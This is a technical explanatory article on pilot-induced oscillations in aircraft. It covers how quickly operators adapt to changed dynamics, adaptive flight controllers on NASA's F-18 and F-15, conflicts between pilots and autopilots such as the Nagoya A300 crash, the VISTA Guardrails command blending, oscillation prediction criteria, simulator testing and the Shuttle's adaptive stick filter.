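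A simulation in *Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Barragan, 2023) shows how much the direction of the change matters. An operator model adapted to a machine much like a rate machine had a phase margin of 53 degrees. When the machine became much like an acceleration machine and the model did not adapt, the margin fell to minus 25 degrees. With the simulation's delays and gains, a swing would then double about every 1.4 seconds. After the opposite change, the unadapted model remained stable but tracked badly.

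Barragan then tested 15 people at Delft University of Technology. They used a side-stick to keep one square on top of another, and pressed a button with the other hand when they thought the machine had changed. Each person did 30 runs, and in 18 of them the machine changed partway through. They were right in 97.1 per cent of the runs, with 12 false alarms and one missed change.

The median time to press the button was 1.73 seconds for the destabilising change and 1.83 seconds for the harmless one. The averages differed more, at 1.82 and 3.03 seconds, because some people took a long time to notice the harmless change. Two earlier Delft experiments, by van Ham and by Plaetinck, found median times of 6.6 and 5.2 seconds for the destabilising change. Their participants saw only the error on the screen, and the two machines were more alike.

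The experiments measured different things, so their times are not directly comparable:

| Experiment | Change in the machine | What the time measures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barragan | Sudden, destabilising | Pressing a button | 1.7 s (median) |
| Barragan | Sudden, harmless | Pressing a button | 1.8 s (median) |
| Plaetinck | Sudden, destabilising, error-only display | Pressing a button | 5.2 s (median) |
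| Van Ham | Sudden, destabilising, error-only display | Pressing a button | 6.6 s (median) |
| Recordings used by Weir and Phatak | Sudden, several kinds | Tracking error settling | About 3 s |
| Sheridan, described by Weir and Phatak | Gradual, over about 6 s | Tracking error settling | About 13 s |

People may adapt before they know that anything has changed. Weir and Phatak cite experiments in which operators adapted within two to three seconds without consciously noticing the change. The time people take to press a button when they notice a change may therefore overstate how long they keep using the old strategy.

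A rule that flagged a change when the error exceeded 3.6 times its normal spread caught 80 of the 90 destabilising changes at Delft. In 38 of those 80 runs, the participants pressed the button before the error reached that threshold, by an average of 6.6 seconds. Barragan suggests that they may have noticed that their stick movements no longer produced the usual response. An error-only display does not show the relationship between stick movement and response, which may help explain the longer times in the earlier experiments.

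In theory, the YF-22 pilot had time to adapt. One full swing of the aircraft lasted 1.5 seconds, and it hit the runway after four or five swings. At Barragan's median detection time, a pilot would notice the change just after the first swing, and at the older adaptation time of three seconds, he would have adapted after two.

However, the laboratory times are almost certainly too short for a pilot in the YF-22's situation, swinging through the air just above a runway. The Delft participants had practised with both machines, knew that a change might come and had nothing else to watch for. Barragan chose them for their skill at similar tasks and left out a sixteenth person who tracked and detected changes poorly. Weir and Phatak also describe simulator tests by Sadoff in which skilled pilots adapted more slowly and made larger errors when the cab moved as an aircraft would.

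The operator may also not have enough time to adapt. In another set of runs, the new machine was so unstable that the error grew unless the operator acted, and operators lost control in about half of the attempts. Weir and Phatak thought the likely reasons included the size of the instability and the mark reaching the edge of the display, after which the operator could not tell how large the error was.

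A smaller change in the aircraft's response gives the pilot less to adapt to. Patel describes a study by Johnson and colleagues in which operators tracked better after a failure if the flight control system was designed to limit the change in response. The same reasoning would favour small differences between modes, though the study examined failures, not planned changes.

### Taking over from an autopilot

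The people in these experiments were already controlling the machine when it changed. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot has been watching rather than flying, and may have no recent experience of how the aircraft responds to the stick. The National Research Council committee found signs in incident reports of a higher risk of oscillation when a pilot had to take over suddenly.

An autopilot can hide a change in the aircraft. As the aircraft becomes harder to control, the autopilot makes larger corrections and keeps the flight steady, so the pilot sees little sign of trouble. When the autopilot disconnects, the pilot takes over an aircraft that may be only marginally stable. A pilot flying by hand might have felt the same deterioration gradually through the controls.

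The committee's example is the crash of an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, at Roselawn in the American Midwest on 31 October 1994. Severe icing is thought to have degraded the aircraft's roll control while the autopilot was flying it. The autopilot masked the problem, and after it disconnected, the pilots never regained stable flight.

In the committee's account of Roselawn, the pilots lost control after the change from automatic to manual flight. The account describes no regular swing sustained by their corrections, so this was not a classic pilot-induced oscillation. The committee still treated such takeovers as cases of post-transition retention, because the pilots did not have an accurate idea of how the aircraft would respond under manual control.

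That explanation is plausible, but the account is stronger evidence of the masking than of the pilots keeping their old technique. They may have used a technique suited to an aircraft without ice, or the ice may have left them with too little roll control for any technique to work. The tracking experiments cannot show which happened, because they measured how quickly people adapted when the response changed while they were already in control.

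## What happens when the machine also adapts or takes over part of the control?

A pilot learning a new aircraft response has a fixed target if the response then stays the same. An adaptive flight controller keeps changing the response in flight, based on the aircraft's motion. The pilot's stick movements produce much of that motion, so the pilot and the controller each change what the other is adjusting to. *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior* reports that flight tests of such controllers had produced unpredicted interactions, which it considers unsurprising in hindsight because the pilot and the software are both adaptive controllers.

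### Two parties correcting one error

In the simplest version of the problem, an aircraft responds too weakly, and the pilot and the machine both try to make up the shortfall. At each step, the pilot makes up a fraction a of it and the machine a fraction b, so the remaining shortfall is (1 − a − b) times the previous one.

A pilot with a = 1.1 overcorrects slightly, applying 1.1 times the correction needed at each step. Working alone, he turns a shortfall of 1 into an excess of 0.1, then a shortfall of 0.01, and the error soon becomes negligible. A machine with b = 1.1 does equally well alone. When both correct the same error, it is multiplied by 1 − 2.2, or −1.2, at each step, so it changes sign and grows by 20 per cent each time. The pair is stable only if a + b is less than 2.

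Delay lowers the limit. If both parties respond to the shortfall from one step earlier, the fractions of it that they correct must add up to less than 1 for the system to settle. If each corrects 60 per cent, either party acting alone would produce swings that shrink by about 23 per cent per step, but together they produce swings that grow by about 10 per cent per step.

In this example, the machine's corrections just add to the pilot's gain. A real adaptive controller also changes its rule for making corrections, and so does the pilot. The best rule for each therefore depends on the rule the other is currently using.

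### How a model reference adaptive controller works

The most common design in this research is model reference adaptive control. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe a version that NASA flew on a modified F-18 fighter. For roll, it works in four steps, which the computer repeats continuously:

1. A reference model calculates the roll rate p_m that an aircraft with good handling would have, given the pilot's stick input.
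2. The controller subtracts the actual roll rate p from p_m to get the error.
3. It changes an adjustable parameter θ at a rate proportional to the error times the roll rate: dθ/dt = Γ(p_m − p)p, where Γ is the learning rate.
4. It adds θp to the pilot's command.

Suppose damage has reduced the aircraft's roll damping, its natural resistance to rolling, so that it rolls right at 12 degrees per second when the model gives 10. The error is −2, and its product with the roll rate is −24, so θ falls. A negative θ opposes the roll and replaces some of the lost damping. When the aircraft rolls left at 12 degrees per second, the error is +2 and the roll rate is −12, so the product is again −24 and θ still falls, as it should.

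The rule works less well when the error has another cause. Suppose something pushes the aircraft steadily to the left, so that it rolls right at 8 degrees per second and left at 12, instead of 10 each way. The error is +2 in both cases, but the product is +16 when rolling right and −24 when rolling left. θ therefore rises and falls with the pilot's manoeuvres, although the damping hasn't changed.

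### What the stability proofs assume

In standard theory, an adaptive controller's tracking error goes to zero if its parameters can cancel the fault and the fault changes slowly or not at all. To include a pilot in the analysis, researchers need a mathematical model of the pilot, and the results depend heavily on which model they choose.

Tansel Yucelen, Yildiray Yildiz and colleagues modelled a pilot who follows a fixed linear rule with a reaction delay. The adaptive controller makes the aircraft behave increasingly like the reference model, so stability depends on whether that pilot could stably fly the reference model. If the reference model responds to a control input with a proportional rate of change, the crossover model's stability limit still applies. Even perfect adaptation therefore can't stabilize the combined system if the pilot's gain is too high for the reference model.

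*An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* points out that the pilot model in that work does not adapt, and introduces one that does. The table compares the two results with the earlier one by Tohidi and Yildiz, in which only the pilot adapts.

| Result | Pilot | Machine | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tohidi and Yildiz | Adapts, with a known and constant delay | Unknown response that does not change | The error goes to zero if the delay is short enough |
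| Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues | Fixed linear rule with a delay | Adaptive controller | The loop is stable if the pilot would be stable with the reference model |
| *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* | Adapts, with a known delay and limited stick travel | Adaptive controller | The error ends up within a fixed band if the delay is short enough |

When both the pilot and the controller adapt, the proof guarantees only that the error will be within a band, rather than zero. The pilot's ideal settings depend on what the controller has learned so far, so they keep changing, and the width of the band depends partly on how fast they can change. The proof also assumes that the pilot knows the undamaged aircraft well, can observe its full state of motion and knows his own delay. None of the three results includes a limit on how fast the control surfaces can move, which is the limit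 that mattered most in the accidents.

A pilot who learns faster narrows the band but also shortens the maximum delay for which the proof guarantees stability. Where the learning terms dominate, doubling the pilot's learning rates cuts that maximum to between a half and a quarter of its previous value. A pilot whose delay exceeds the maximum loses the guarantee but may still be stable.

A machine that adapts too slowly can also cause oscillation, as a simulation in the same work shows. It paired an adaptive simulated pilot, whose delay was 0.3 seconds, with a Boeing 747 made unstable by a fault. After 35 seconds, the aircraft's elevator lost 40 per cent of its effect. With the controller's main learning rate set to 1, the pilot and controller tracked well together. With the rate at 0.01, the controller was too slow to remove the instability and left much of the work to the pilot, whose commands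 oscillated rapidly and hit their limits. The addition example does not show this problem because it contains no fault that needs prompt repair. However, the simulation did not include a human pilot and compared only two settings.

### The F-18 flights

NASA tested three adaptive controllers on the F-18, each added to an ordinary controller that also served as the baseline. The simple one used the update rule above. A restrained one added terms that damped the parameters and slowed learning during large motions. The third, which Hanson and colleagues call onMRAC+, had an additional parameter in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

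The restraining terms addressed a problem that appeared in the simulator. When the pilot made rapid commands, or the parameters could not fully cancel the fault, the simple controller kept adapting until the control surfaces reached their speed limit and the loop became unstable.

The computer simulated two kinds of damage in flight. It cut either pitch damping by 80 per cent or roll damping by 117 per cent, so that a roll, once begun, tended to speed up on its own. With the pitch fault, two pilots kept a target aircraft in their sights during a 2 g turn. With the roll fault, they flew in formation behind another aircraft. In each task, the pilot first moved into position and then began fine tracking.

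Adaptation helped most in the opening phase, where all three controllers improved the ratings for both faults. With the pitch fault and no adaptation, one pilot worked so hard that he lost too much speed to attempt the fine tracking. But adaptation did little for fine tracking with the pitch fault, and with the roll fault only the disturbance controller fully restored good ratings.

That same controller made the healthy aircraft handle worse. One pilot gave it a Cooper-Harper rating of 5 in the opening phase and a PIO rating of 3, and said he had to back off and let the motion die out. Hanson and colleagues found that the controller's disturbance parameter was swinging during the manoeuvre, although there was no sign of turbulence or the target's jet wash. The parameter was changing the pilot's pitch commands, which made the aircraft less predictable. He responded with larger inputs, which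 disturbed the parameter further.

A severe roll oscillation occurred with the restrained controller and the roll fault. The F-18 was flying close behind the target, and the target's wingtip vortex put more lift on one of the F-18's wings than the other. This produced a steady roll error, as in the example of the constant push. θ was initially at the value that cancelled the fault. Then the aircraft rolled in a direction that, combined with the steady error, drove θ towards zero, and the fault returned. About two seconds later, another roll in that direction drove θ to the opposite of its correct value, so the controller added to the fault instead of cancelling it, and the oscillation began.

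The ratings come from the pilot's second attempt at the task, in which he may have flown more gently because of what had just happened. He commanded smaller roll rates in the opening phase than he did with the other two controllers.

A milder form of the same trouble appeared with the pitch fault, this time caused by one pilot's technique. He habitually held some rudder against his roll input, which produced a steady roll error, and the controller adapted to it. The other pilot did not use the pedals for this task, so the controller's adaptation depended partly on a habit unrelated to the damage. The first pilot's pitch tracking error was about as small as on the healthy aircraft, yet he rated the damaged aircraft 5, compared with 2 for the healthy one with the baseline controller.

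In flight, the simple controller showed no significant side effects, although it had failed in the simulator. The controller with the added restraint produced the severe oscillation. There were too few pilots and flights to establish that simple controllers are safer, but the results do show that a simulator can be a poor guide to which interaction will appear in the air. Hanson and colleagues thought that filtering steady errors out of the roll adaptation would fix the problem, as a similar filter had in pitch.

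### The F-15 flights

In early 2006 NASA had flown a different adaptive controller on a modified F-15. It used a small neural network, in effect a weighted sum of errors and commands whose weights changed in flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests in which the computer froze the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With only the right stabilator moving, pulling the stick back rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it.

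The first time Pilot A flew in formation with this failure and no adaptation, he rated the fine tracking a 5 and reported a "real huge PIO tendency". On a later date, he rated it a 3 with the same failure. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, and subsequent ratings from both pilots were better than the engineers had expected, which left little for the network to improve.

The table gives the fine tracking ratings, with Pilot A's second attempt in the first row. The angle is the stuck surface's offset from its normal position. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately once the adaptation was on.

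| Failure and pilot | Cooper-Harper, no adaptation | Cooper-Harper, with adaptation | PIO rating, no adaptation | PIO rating, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, Pilot A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 to 3 |
| 0°, Pilot B | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 4 | Pitch 2, roll 4 |
| −2°, Pilot A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2°, Pilot B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 5 |
| −4°, Pilot A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4°, Pilot B | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 | 2 | Pitch 2, roll 2 |

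Adaptation clearly helped Pilot A with the −2 degree failure, and he said the sluggishness and the coupling between pitch and roll had gone. The same failure with adaptation led to a roll oscillation for Pilot B. For small movements, the aircraft responds the same way to all three failures, so the size of the failure cannot explain the differences. The network had learned different weights in different flights.

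The pilots' own adaptation probably contributed. They had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to compensate for the lopsided aircraft. This made their pitch and roll inputs correlated, and Bosworth noted in slides on these tests that correlated inputs are harder for an adaptive system to deal with. The errors also revealed less about the damage as the pilot compensated better.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll trouble to two weights in the network. One fed roll into the pitch commands, which reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. The other could have corrected the distortion if it had grown from 0.15 to 0.5 in size, but it hardly changed. The engineers had given the network a dead zone, a range of small errors it ignored, so that it would not adapt to trivial disturbances. They set it at 120 per cent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated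 flying. The roll errors in the oscillation were smaller than that, so the network did not adapt to them.

On the F-18, the parameter changed during the event and set off the oscillation. But when Bosworth and Williams-Hayes froze the F-15 network's weights at their final values in a mathematical model, the strange roll response remained. Pilot B was therefore struggling mainly with a bad response that the network had already settled into, which is closer to the YF-22's bad mode than to a pilot and a network each reacting to the other's changes.

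Klyde's group has worked on a remedy for such interactions. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a device that changes the gain on the pilot's commands when an oscillation threatens and pushes back on the stick to alert the pilot that it is active. The device also changes how the aircraft responds, so without the force on the stick the pilot would have another unannounced change to detect.

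### When the goals differ

In all these flights, the pilot and the controller worked towards the same result. Benjamin Chasnov, Lillian Ratliff and Samuel Burden, engineers at the University of Washington, studied cases where the person and the machine had different goals. Volunteers moved a computer cursor to keep a score on the screen as low as possible, while an algorithm adjusted its action to lower a different score. Each score depended on both the volunteer's action and the algorithm's.

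Each pair of person and algorithm settled into a stable outcome, which depended on how fast the algorithm adapted. When it adapted slowly, they reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing alone. When it adapted fast, they settled near the outcome that is best for a person who moves first and knows how the machine will respond. Another algorithm learned how people reacted to its strategy and led them to the outcome that was best for the machine, though each person was still responding sensibly to the penalty they saw.

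The functions each party tried to minimise in these experiments were simple curves whose balance points the researchers could calculate beforehand. Other games have no stable balance point. If one party gains by moving in the same direction as the other, while the other gains by moving the opposite way, they circle each other endlessly. If each moves by half the other's position at every step, the circle widens by about 12 per cent per step.

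Opposed goals can also make the two inputs drift steadily apart. Suppose a pilot tries to descend one unit while an autopilot is set to climb one unit, and at each step each adds a quarter of its own error to its input. The aircraft flies level because the inputs cancel, but both errors remain, so after 20 steps the pilot's input has reached −5 and the autopilot's +5. The flight path doesn't show the conflict until one of them reaches a limit or lets go.

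### The Nagoya accident

Something very similar happened to a China Airlines Airbus A300 on its approach to Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which commands a climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot while the mode was still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the glide path, moving the elevators nose-down. The autopilot responded by moving the much larger horizontal stabiliser nose-up, from about 5 to about 12 degrees in roughly 20 seconds.

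In that mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. When the crew did disconnect it, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft slowed, and an automatic protection system added full thrust, which pitched the nose up further because the engines were under the wings. The captain took over and tried to stop the climb, then decided to go around. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

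The aircraft diverged without oscillating, so this was aircraft-pilot coupling but not a pilot-induced oscillation. The autopilot followed a fixed rule, so it was not adaptive in the way the NASA controllers were. It kept adding nose-up trim as long as the aircraft was not climbing, while the first officer kept pushing the controls forward as long as the aircraft did not descend.

A fixed division of work might seem to avoid such contests. In the usual arrangement, the autopilot flies until it can't cope and then hands over to the pilot. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, argue that this handover tends to be late and abrupt, and brings the pilot back at what may be the worst moment. They propose watching how much capacity the control surfaces have left, which they measure as

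c = 1 − |u|/u_max

where u is the present control input and u_max its limit. A surface at 80 per cent of its limit has a reserve of 0.2. In one of their schemes the pilot takes over when the reserve runs low. In another he stays a supervisor and, after a failure, gives the autopilot two estimates that help it to adjust. They tested both in simulations with an airline pilot and several students, and report smaller tracking errors and larger reserves. At Nagoya, a reserve display of this kind would have fallen steadily during those 20 seconds, well before the climb began.

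### Blending the commands on the VISTA F-16

A computer can also divide control between the pilot and the machine, continuously varying each one's share. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of such a system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. Guardrails was meant to keep the aircraft within limits on altitude, g load and position while a pilot deliberately tried to exceed them.

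Guardrails combines the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a turn through 180 degrees at constant altitude:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot has full control, and at 1 the backup does. To set the weight, the computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began at once, and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along that path. Then

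λ = e^(−βh)

for a positive margin, where β is a constant. Far from a limit the weight is close to 0, and it approaches 1 as the margin disappears.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet (5,700 metres) and a ceiling of 22,700 feet (6,900 metres). The pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The weight never reached 1, so he always kept some control. When he turned away from a limit, the weight fell quickly and control returned to him.

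While the pilot was pushing against a limit, however, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Singletary and colleagues call the motion mild and attribute it to fluctuations in λ, which made the system switch rapidly between the pilot's input and the backup's opposing input. As the aircraft neared the limit, the backup's input gained weight and moved the aircraft away. That restored the margin and returned weight to the input of the pilot, who was still pushing toward the limit.

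A simplified calculation suggests that the pilot's effort also sets the gain of this loop. Measure both commands from the one that keeps the aircraft level, and suppose the pilot pushes towards the floor with strength P while the backup pulls up with strength B. They balance when

λ = P/(P + B)

Near that balance, each unit of margin lost changes the blended command by βP. This gain doubles if the pilot pushes twice as hard, and the aircraft also settles closer to the floor. Altitude responds to the command with a lag, so a high enough gain can make the altitude oscillate even if the pilot holds the stick still, unlike in a classic pilot-induced oscillation. The calculation shows only the direction of the effect because it treats the backup's pull as constant, while the real backup also steadied the aircraft.

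Singletary and colleagues noted that they could have reduced the bobbing by setting the weight to take more authority from the pilot near a limit, or by making the backup manoeuvre more forceful. They did neither, because they prioritised leaving the pilot adequate control there. In another of their tests, however, the pilot had almost no control over where the aircraft went. It was flying along the edge of a forbidden area, and the pilot made aggressive roll commands towards the area for about 25 seconds, but the weight stayed close to 1 and the aircraft hardly rolled.

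The team also wanted Guardrails to intervene later, because it had become active rather far above the floor. With this weighting formula, intervening later requires a larger β, which raises the gain in the simplified calculation. A pilot who kept full control for longer would therefore probably experience more bobbing once he reached the limit.

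## How well can engineers predict and suppress these oscillations?

Engineers can predict pilot-induced oscillations fairly well when the aircraft's response stays in proportion to the pilot's input. They do much worse when a control surface reaches its rate limit or the flight control computer changes modes, and those conditions produce most of the severe cases. Devices that reduce the stick's gain when an oscillation seems likely have helped in some flight trials and made the problem worse in others.

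### Two measures of the aircraft

Most prediction criteria use only the aircraft's response, because engineers can calculate that before anyone flies. They account for the pilot through their thresholds, which come from pilots' ratings of earlier aircraft. A popular criterion uses two measures, bandwidth and phase delay.

When the stick moves smoothly back and forth, the aircraft's pitch attitude follows with a lag that increases with the frequency of the motion. The National Research Council committee defines bandwidth, for an aircraft that handles well, as the frequency at which this lag reaches 135 degrees. A pilot who reacted instantly would still have a phase margin of 45 degrees at that frequency, so a high bandwidth lets pilots control the aircraft tightly without much anticipation.

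Phase delay measures how steeply the lag grows once it passes 180 degrees. If the lag reaches 180 degrees at frequency ω₁₈₀, engineers find the lag φ at twice that frequency, in radians, and calculate

τp = (φ − π) / (2ω₁₈₀)

When the phase delay is large, a small increase in the pilot's gain takes the loop from steady tracking to oscillation with little warning.

If an aircraft's rotation rate is proportional to the pilot's input after a pure delay of τ seconds, its attitude lags the input by π/2 + ωτ radians at frequency ω. The bandwidth is π/(4τ) and the phase delay is τ/2. A delay of 0.2 seconds gives a bandwidth of 3.9 rad/s and a phase delay of 0.1 seconds. Doubling the delay halves the bandwidth and doubles the phase delay.

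Under the criterion, an aircraft is classed as resistant to pitch oscillation during approach and landing if its bandwidth is between 1 and 6 rad/s and its phase delay is at most 0.15 seconds. For precision tracking and rapid manoeuvres away from the runway, the phase delay limit is 0.19 seconds. In the idealised aircraft, these limits correspond to delays of 0.30 and 0.38 seconds, excluding the pilot's own delay. The Shuttle orbiter's fifth free flight falls just on the susceptible side of the boundary.

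### How often the criteria are right

David Mitchell and David Klyde compared this criterion with three rivals on 207 research cases, 91 of which had produced oscillations. Shafer and Steinmetz (2001), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillation Research*, published the comparison among the proceedings of a NASA workshop. The rival criteria work as follows:

- Gibson's criterion uses the frequency at which the lag reaches 180 degrees and the rate at which the lag grows beyond it.
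- The Neal-Smith criterion adds a simple pilot model and calculates how much the pilot must anticipate and how strongly the loop resonates.
- The Smith-Geddes criterion estimates the pilot's crossover frequency and predicts an oscillation if the aircraft's lag there exceeds 180 degrees.

Mitchell and Klyde's totals give these numbers of errors:

| Criterion | Correct, of 207 | Oscillations missed, of 91 | False alarms, of 116 |
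|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth and phase delay | 188 | 13 | 6 |
| Gibson | 166 | 25 | 16 |
| Neal-Smith | 158 | 16 | 33 |
| Smith-Geddes | 133 | 9 | 65 |

The Smith-Geddes criterion missed the fewest oscillations, but it flagged more than half of the harmless cases. On a separate set of 49 cases from real aircraft, the bandwidth criterion was right 45 times, and all four errors were missed oscillations.

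These scores probably overstate how well the bandwidth criterion predicts oscillations. Mitchell had helped to develop it, and the National Research Council committee notes that Bjorkman's flights, a standard source of research cases, strongly influenced where engineers drew the boundaries. A Boeing experiment in the same proceedings is a more independent check. Ken Rossitto and Edmund Field used an aircraft that could imitate others to simulate landing a million-pound (450-tonne) transport. Pilots reported a tendency to oscillate in every configuration with a phase delay above 0.15 seconds.

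### What the criteria leave out

The X-15 and the YF-12 both oscillated even though they meet the bandwidth criterion, which describes only the response to small stick movements. Mitchell and Klyde recommended measuring the response to inputs of every size, up to the largest possible. These measurements would reveal some of the lag that rate limiting adds, but they become less reliable once the response is no longer proportional to the input.

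The criteria also assume that the stick gain is already suitable. John Gibson, a former British Aerospace engineer, gave the workshop an example from research on vertical-landing aircraft. As the phase delay grew, a low-gain design became merely untidy to control, while a high-gain design that had met the usual standards developed a dangerous oscillation.

Whether an aircraft passes a test for phase delay can depend on how engineers define the pilot's input. On the Boeing 777, the phase delay in roll was always below 0.14 seconds when measured from the position of the control wheel, but between 0.2 and 0.34 seconds when measured from the force on the wheel. The limit for roll is about 0.17 seconds, so the aircraft passed only when engineers measured from position. Pilots found no tendency to oscillate in demanding tests, which supports measuring that way.

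Some measures of the YF-22's control system did not fit existing criteria well, although test pilots liked how the aircraft handled. For the production F-22, engineers returned to a more conventional control system, partly so that the calculations would agree with pilots' comments. Choosing a design that existing criteria can assess has some safety benefit in itself.

Holger Duda, an engineer at the German aerospace centre DLR, proposed the rate-limiting criterion now known as the open loop onset point. To apply it, an engineer finds the frequency at which a control surface first reaches its maximum speed, then calculates the gain and lag around the whole pilot-aircraft loop at that frequency. Certain combinations of gain and lag form a forbidden zone. Rate limiting adds lag, and if the loop's gain is still high when limiting begins, the total lag can reach 180 degrees before the gain drops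 below one.

In 1997 the National Research Council committee called this approach sound but noted that nobody had yet used piloted simulations to check its assumptions about the pilot. Mariano, Guglieri and Ragazzi later examined whether the approach and the bandwidth criterion also work for helicopters in *Application of pilot induced oscillations prediction criteria to rotorcraft*.

### The record of simulators

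A piloted simulator can test mode changes and failures that no formula covers. Yet many pilots flew the YF-22's accident profile under the exact same conditions in a simulator without motion, and none reproduced the oscillation. A motionless simulator also could not reproduce the T-38's oscillation, because the T-38's bobweight moved the stick in response to the aircraft's acceleration, and a stationary cockpit does not accelerate.

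Simulation before the Shuttle's landing tests gave no useful warning. After the fifth flight, NASA's engineers found tracking tasks that exposed the problem in a fixed simulator, and could then use the simulator to compare repairs. According to the National Research Council committee, once an oscillation has occurred in flight, engineers can nearly always devise a simulator task that shows the same tendency, but the less realistic the simulator, the more artificial the task has to be.

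Some simulator tests did reveal problems in advance, but people dismissed the results. Gibson described an aircraft that oscillated in pitch, roll or both on each of its first five flights. On the sixth, a growing pitch oscillation developed during a landing that had begun routinely. Engineers had already found the problem in simulation but had set it aside because "pilots wouldn't fly like that". The committee knew of other cases in which an ignored result was followed by a full oscillation.

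A warning can also be less obvious than an oscillation. The Boeing 777's problem showed up in the simulator as higher workload and poorer performance, so an engineer looking only for oscillations in the recordings would have missed it.

The committee's members disagreed fiercely about simulators without motion but eventually agreed that a well-prepared one can reliably reveal many of these tendencies. Their main evidence was experience with dozens of aircraft whose faults engineers had found in simulation and then corrected. This evidence is hard to check because a fault corrected before the first flight never appears in an accident report. For the same reason, a list of famous accidents makes simulators look worse than they are.

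Researchers have tested simulators more directly by trying to reproduce severe oscillations from flight tests. The simulators reproduced only some of them, and pilots rated the aircraft somewhat better than they had in flight. But every configuration with a severe problem in flight showed some tendency to oscillate in the simulator, for every pilot. Simulators therefore seem better at showing which of two designs is worse than at showing whether either is safe.

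### Why tests need demanding tasks

A relaxed pilot may have a gain margin of three, so an ordinary approach can go well even in an aircraft that would oscillate if he more than tripled his gain. A test for these oscillations therefore has to make the pilot raise his gain.

Calspan, a flight research company, demonstrated this to several committee members in a modified Learjet. The pilot lined up with a ditch 300 feet (91 metres) to the side of the runway. At a height of about 150 feet (46 metres), the instructor told him to move across and land in the normal touchdown zone. With the normal control system, he did this easily. The crew then made the control surfaces respond as if their actuators were slower. The aircraft flew normally until the sideways correction. The pilot's inputs then drove the control system to its rate limit, and an oscillation began close to the ground. The instructor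 had to abandon the landing.

On the next approach with the same slow actuators, the pilot changed his technique and avoided the trouble. A test pilot who flies an aircraft repeatedly may adapt this way without noticing, so the National Research Council committee wanted each pilot's first impressions to get special attention. Customers' pilots, rather than Boeing's, were the first to encounter several of the 777's oscillations. Airbus tried to include pilots new to the aircraft, test pilots who rarely cause oscillations, and pilots with experience of them.

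The committee suggested tasks such as holding a formation position to within 2 feet (0.6 metres) and flying along a runway at a height of about 5 feet (1.5 metres). It also recommended tasks that might never occur in service. Programme managers and pilots often object that such flying is unrealistic. They have a point, because any pilot-aircraft loop with a delay will oscillate if the gain is high enough, so every aircraft would fail a sufficiently difficult task.

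One solution is to set the difficulty of test manoeuvres in advance. The US Army's helicopter standard specifies how precisely and aggressively the pilot must fly each manoeuvre. Simulator tests of the LHX helicopter to this standard predicted problems that many pilots had not noticed when flying the test vehicle. The problems appeared in flight once pilots flew the same manoeuvres to the same standard.

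Saab's "klonk" test goes further and prescribes the stick movements themselves:

1. Move the stick fully one way in pitch and hold it for a chosen time.
2. Move it fully the other way and hold it until the nose reaches the peak of its response to the first movement.
3. Reverse the stick again and hold it until the nose reaches the opposite peak.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of reversals, adding full roll inputs that reverse with the pitch inputs and fade slowly in between.
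5. Check that the aircraft is still stable and controllable, then repeat with different timings.

The timing imitates a pilot in a developed oscillation, who reverses the stick when the attitude peaks. The test shows only whether the aircraft would survive such an oscillation, not whether a pilot would get into one. According to the committee, the test worked well for finding the build-up of delay seen in the second Gripen crash.

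### The Shuttle's adaptive stick filter

If testing reveals a problem late in a programme, engineers may not be able to fit faster actuators. They could instead reduce the stick's gain only when an oscillation is likely. Smith and Edwards (1980) designed a filter to do this for the orbiter in *Design of a Nonlinear Adaptive Filter for Suppression of Shuttle Pilot-Induced Oscillation*.

The orbiter's computer converted stick movement into a pitch command with the formula

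command = (0.36 + 0.0484K|d|)d

where d is the stick's movement in degrees beyond a small dead zone. Without the filter, K is always 1, and the second term makes the response steeper for large movements. The filter changes K in four steps:

1. It estimates how fast the stick has been moving, using an average that takes several seconds to build up.
2. It makes a similar estimate of how far the stick has been moving.
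3. It divides the speed by the distance, which gives a rough measure of the frequency of the movements.
4. It lowers K as that frequency rises, to a minimum of −0.15.

For a stick movement of 10 degrees, d is 8.85 and the normal command is 6.98. With K at its minimum, the command falls to 2.62, a reduction of more than 60 per cent. The filter also treats movements smaller than 4.5 degrees as 4.5 degrees, which lowers the estimated frequency and leaves gentle corrections nearly unchanged.

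This filter weakens fast inputs without adding lag, because it adjusts the gain slowly and passes the stick movement itself straight through. An ordinary smoothing filter would delay the inputs as well as weaken them.

Smith and Edwards tested the suppression filter with a simulated orbiter and a pilot model with constant gain. At a gain where the unfiltered loop was just becoming unstable, the filtered loop settled in about one cycle. The filter roughly doubled the gain margin, and at still higher gains the oscillation stayed bounded.

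However, the simulated pilot was unrealistically restrained, because it never raised its gain when the aircraft responded too weakly. Hanke argued that real pilots do raise their gain when rate limiting weakens the response, and a filter weakens it too.

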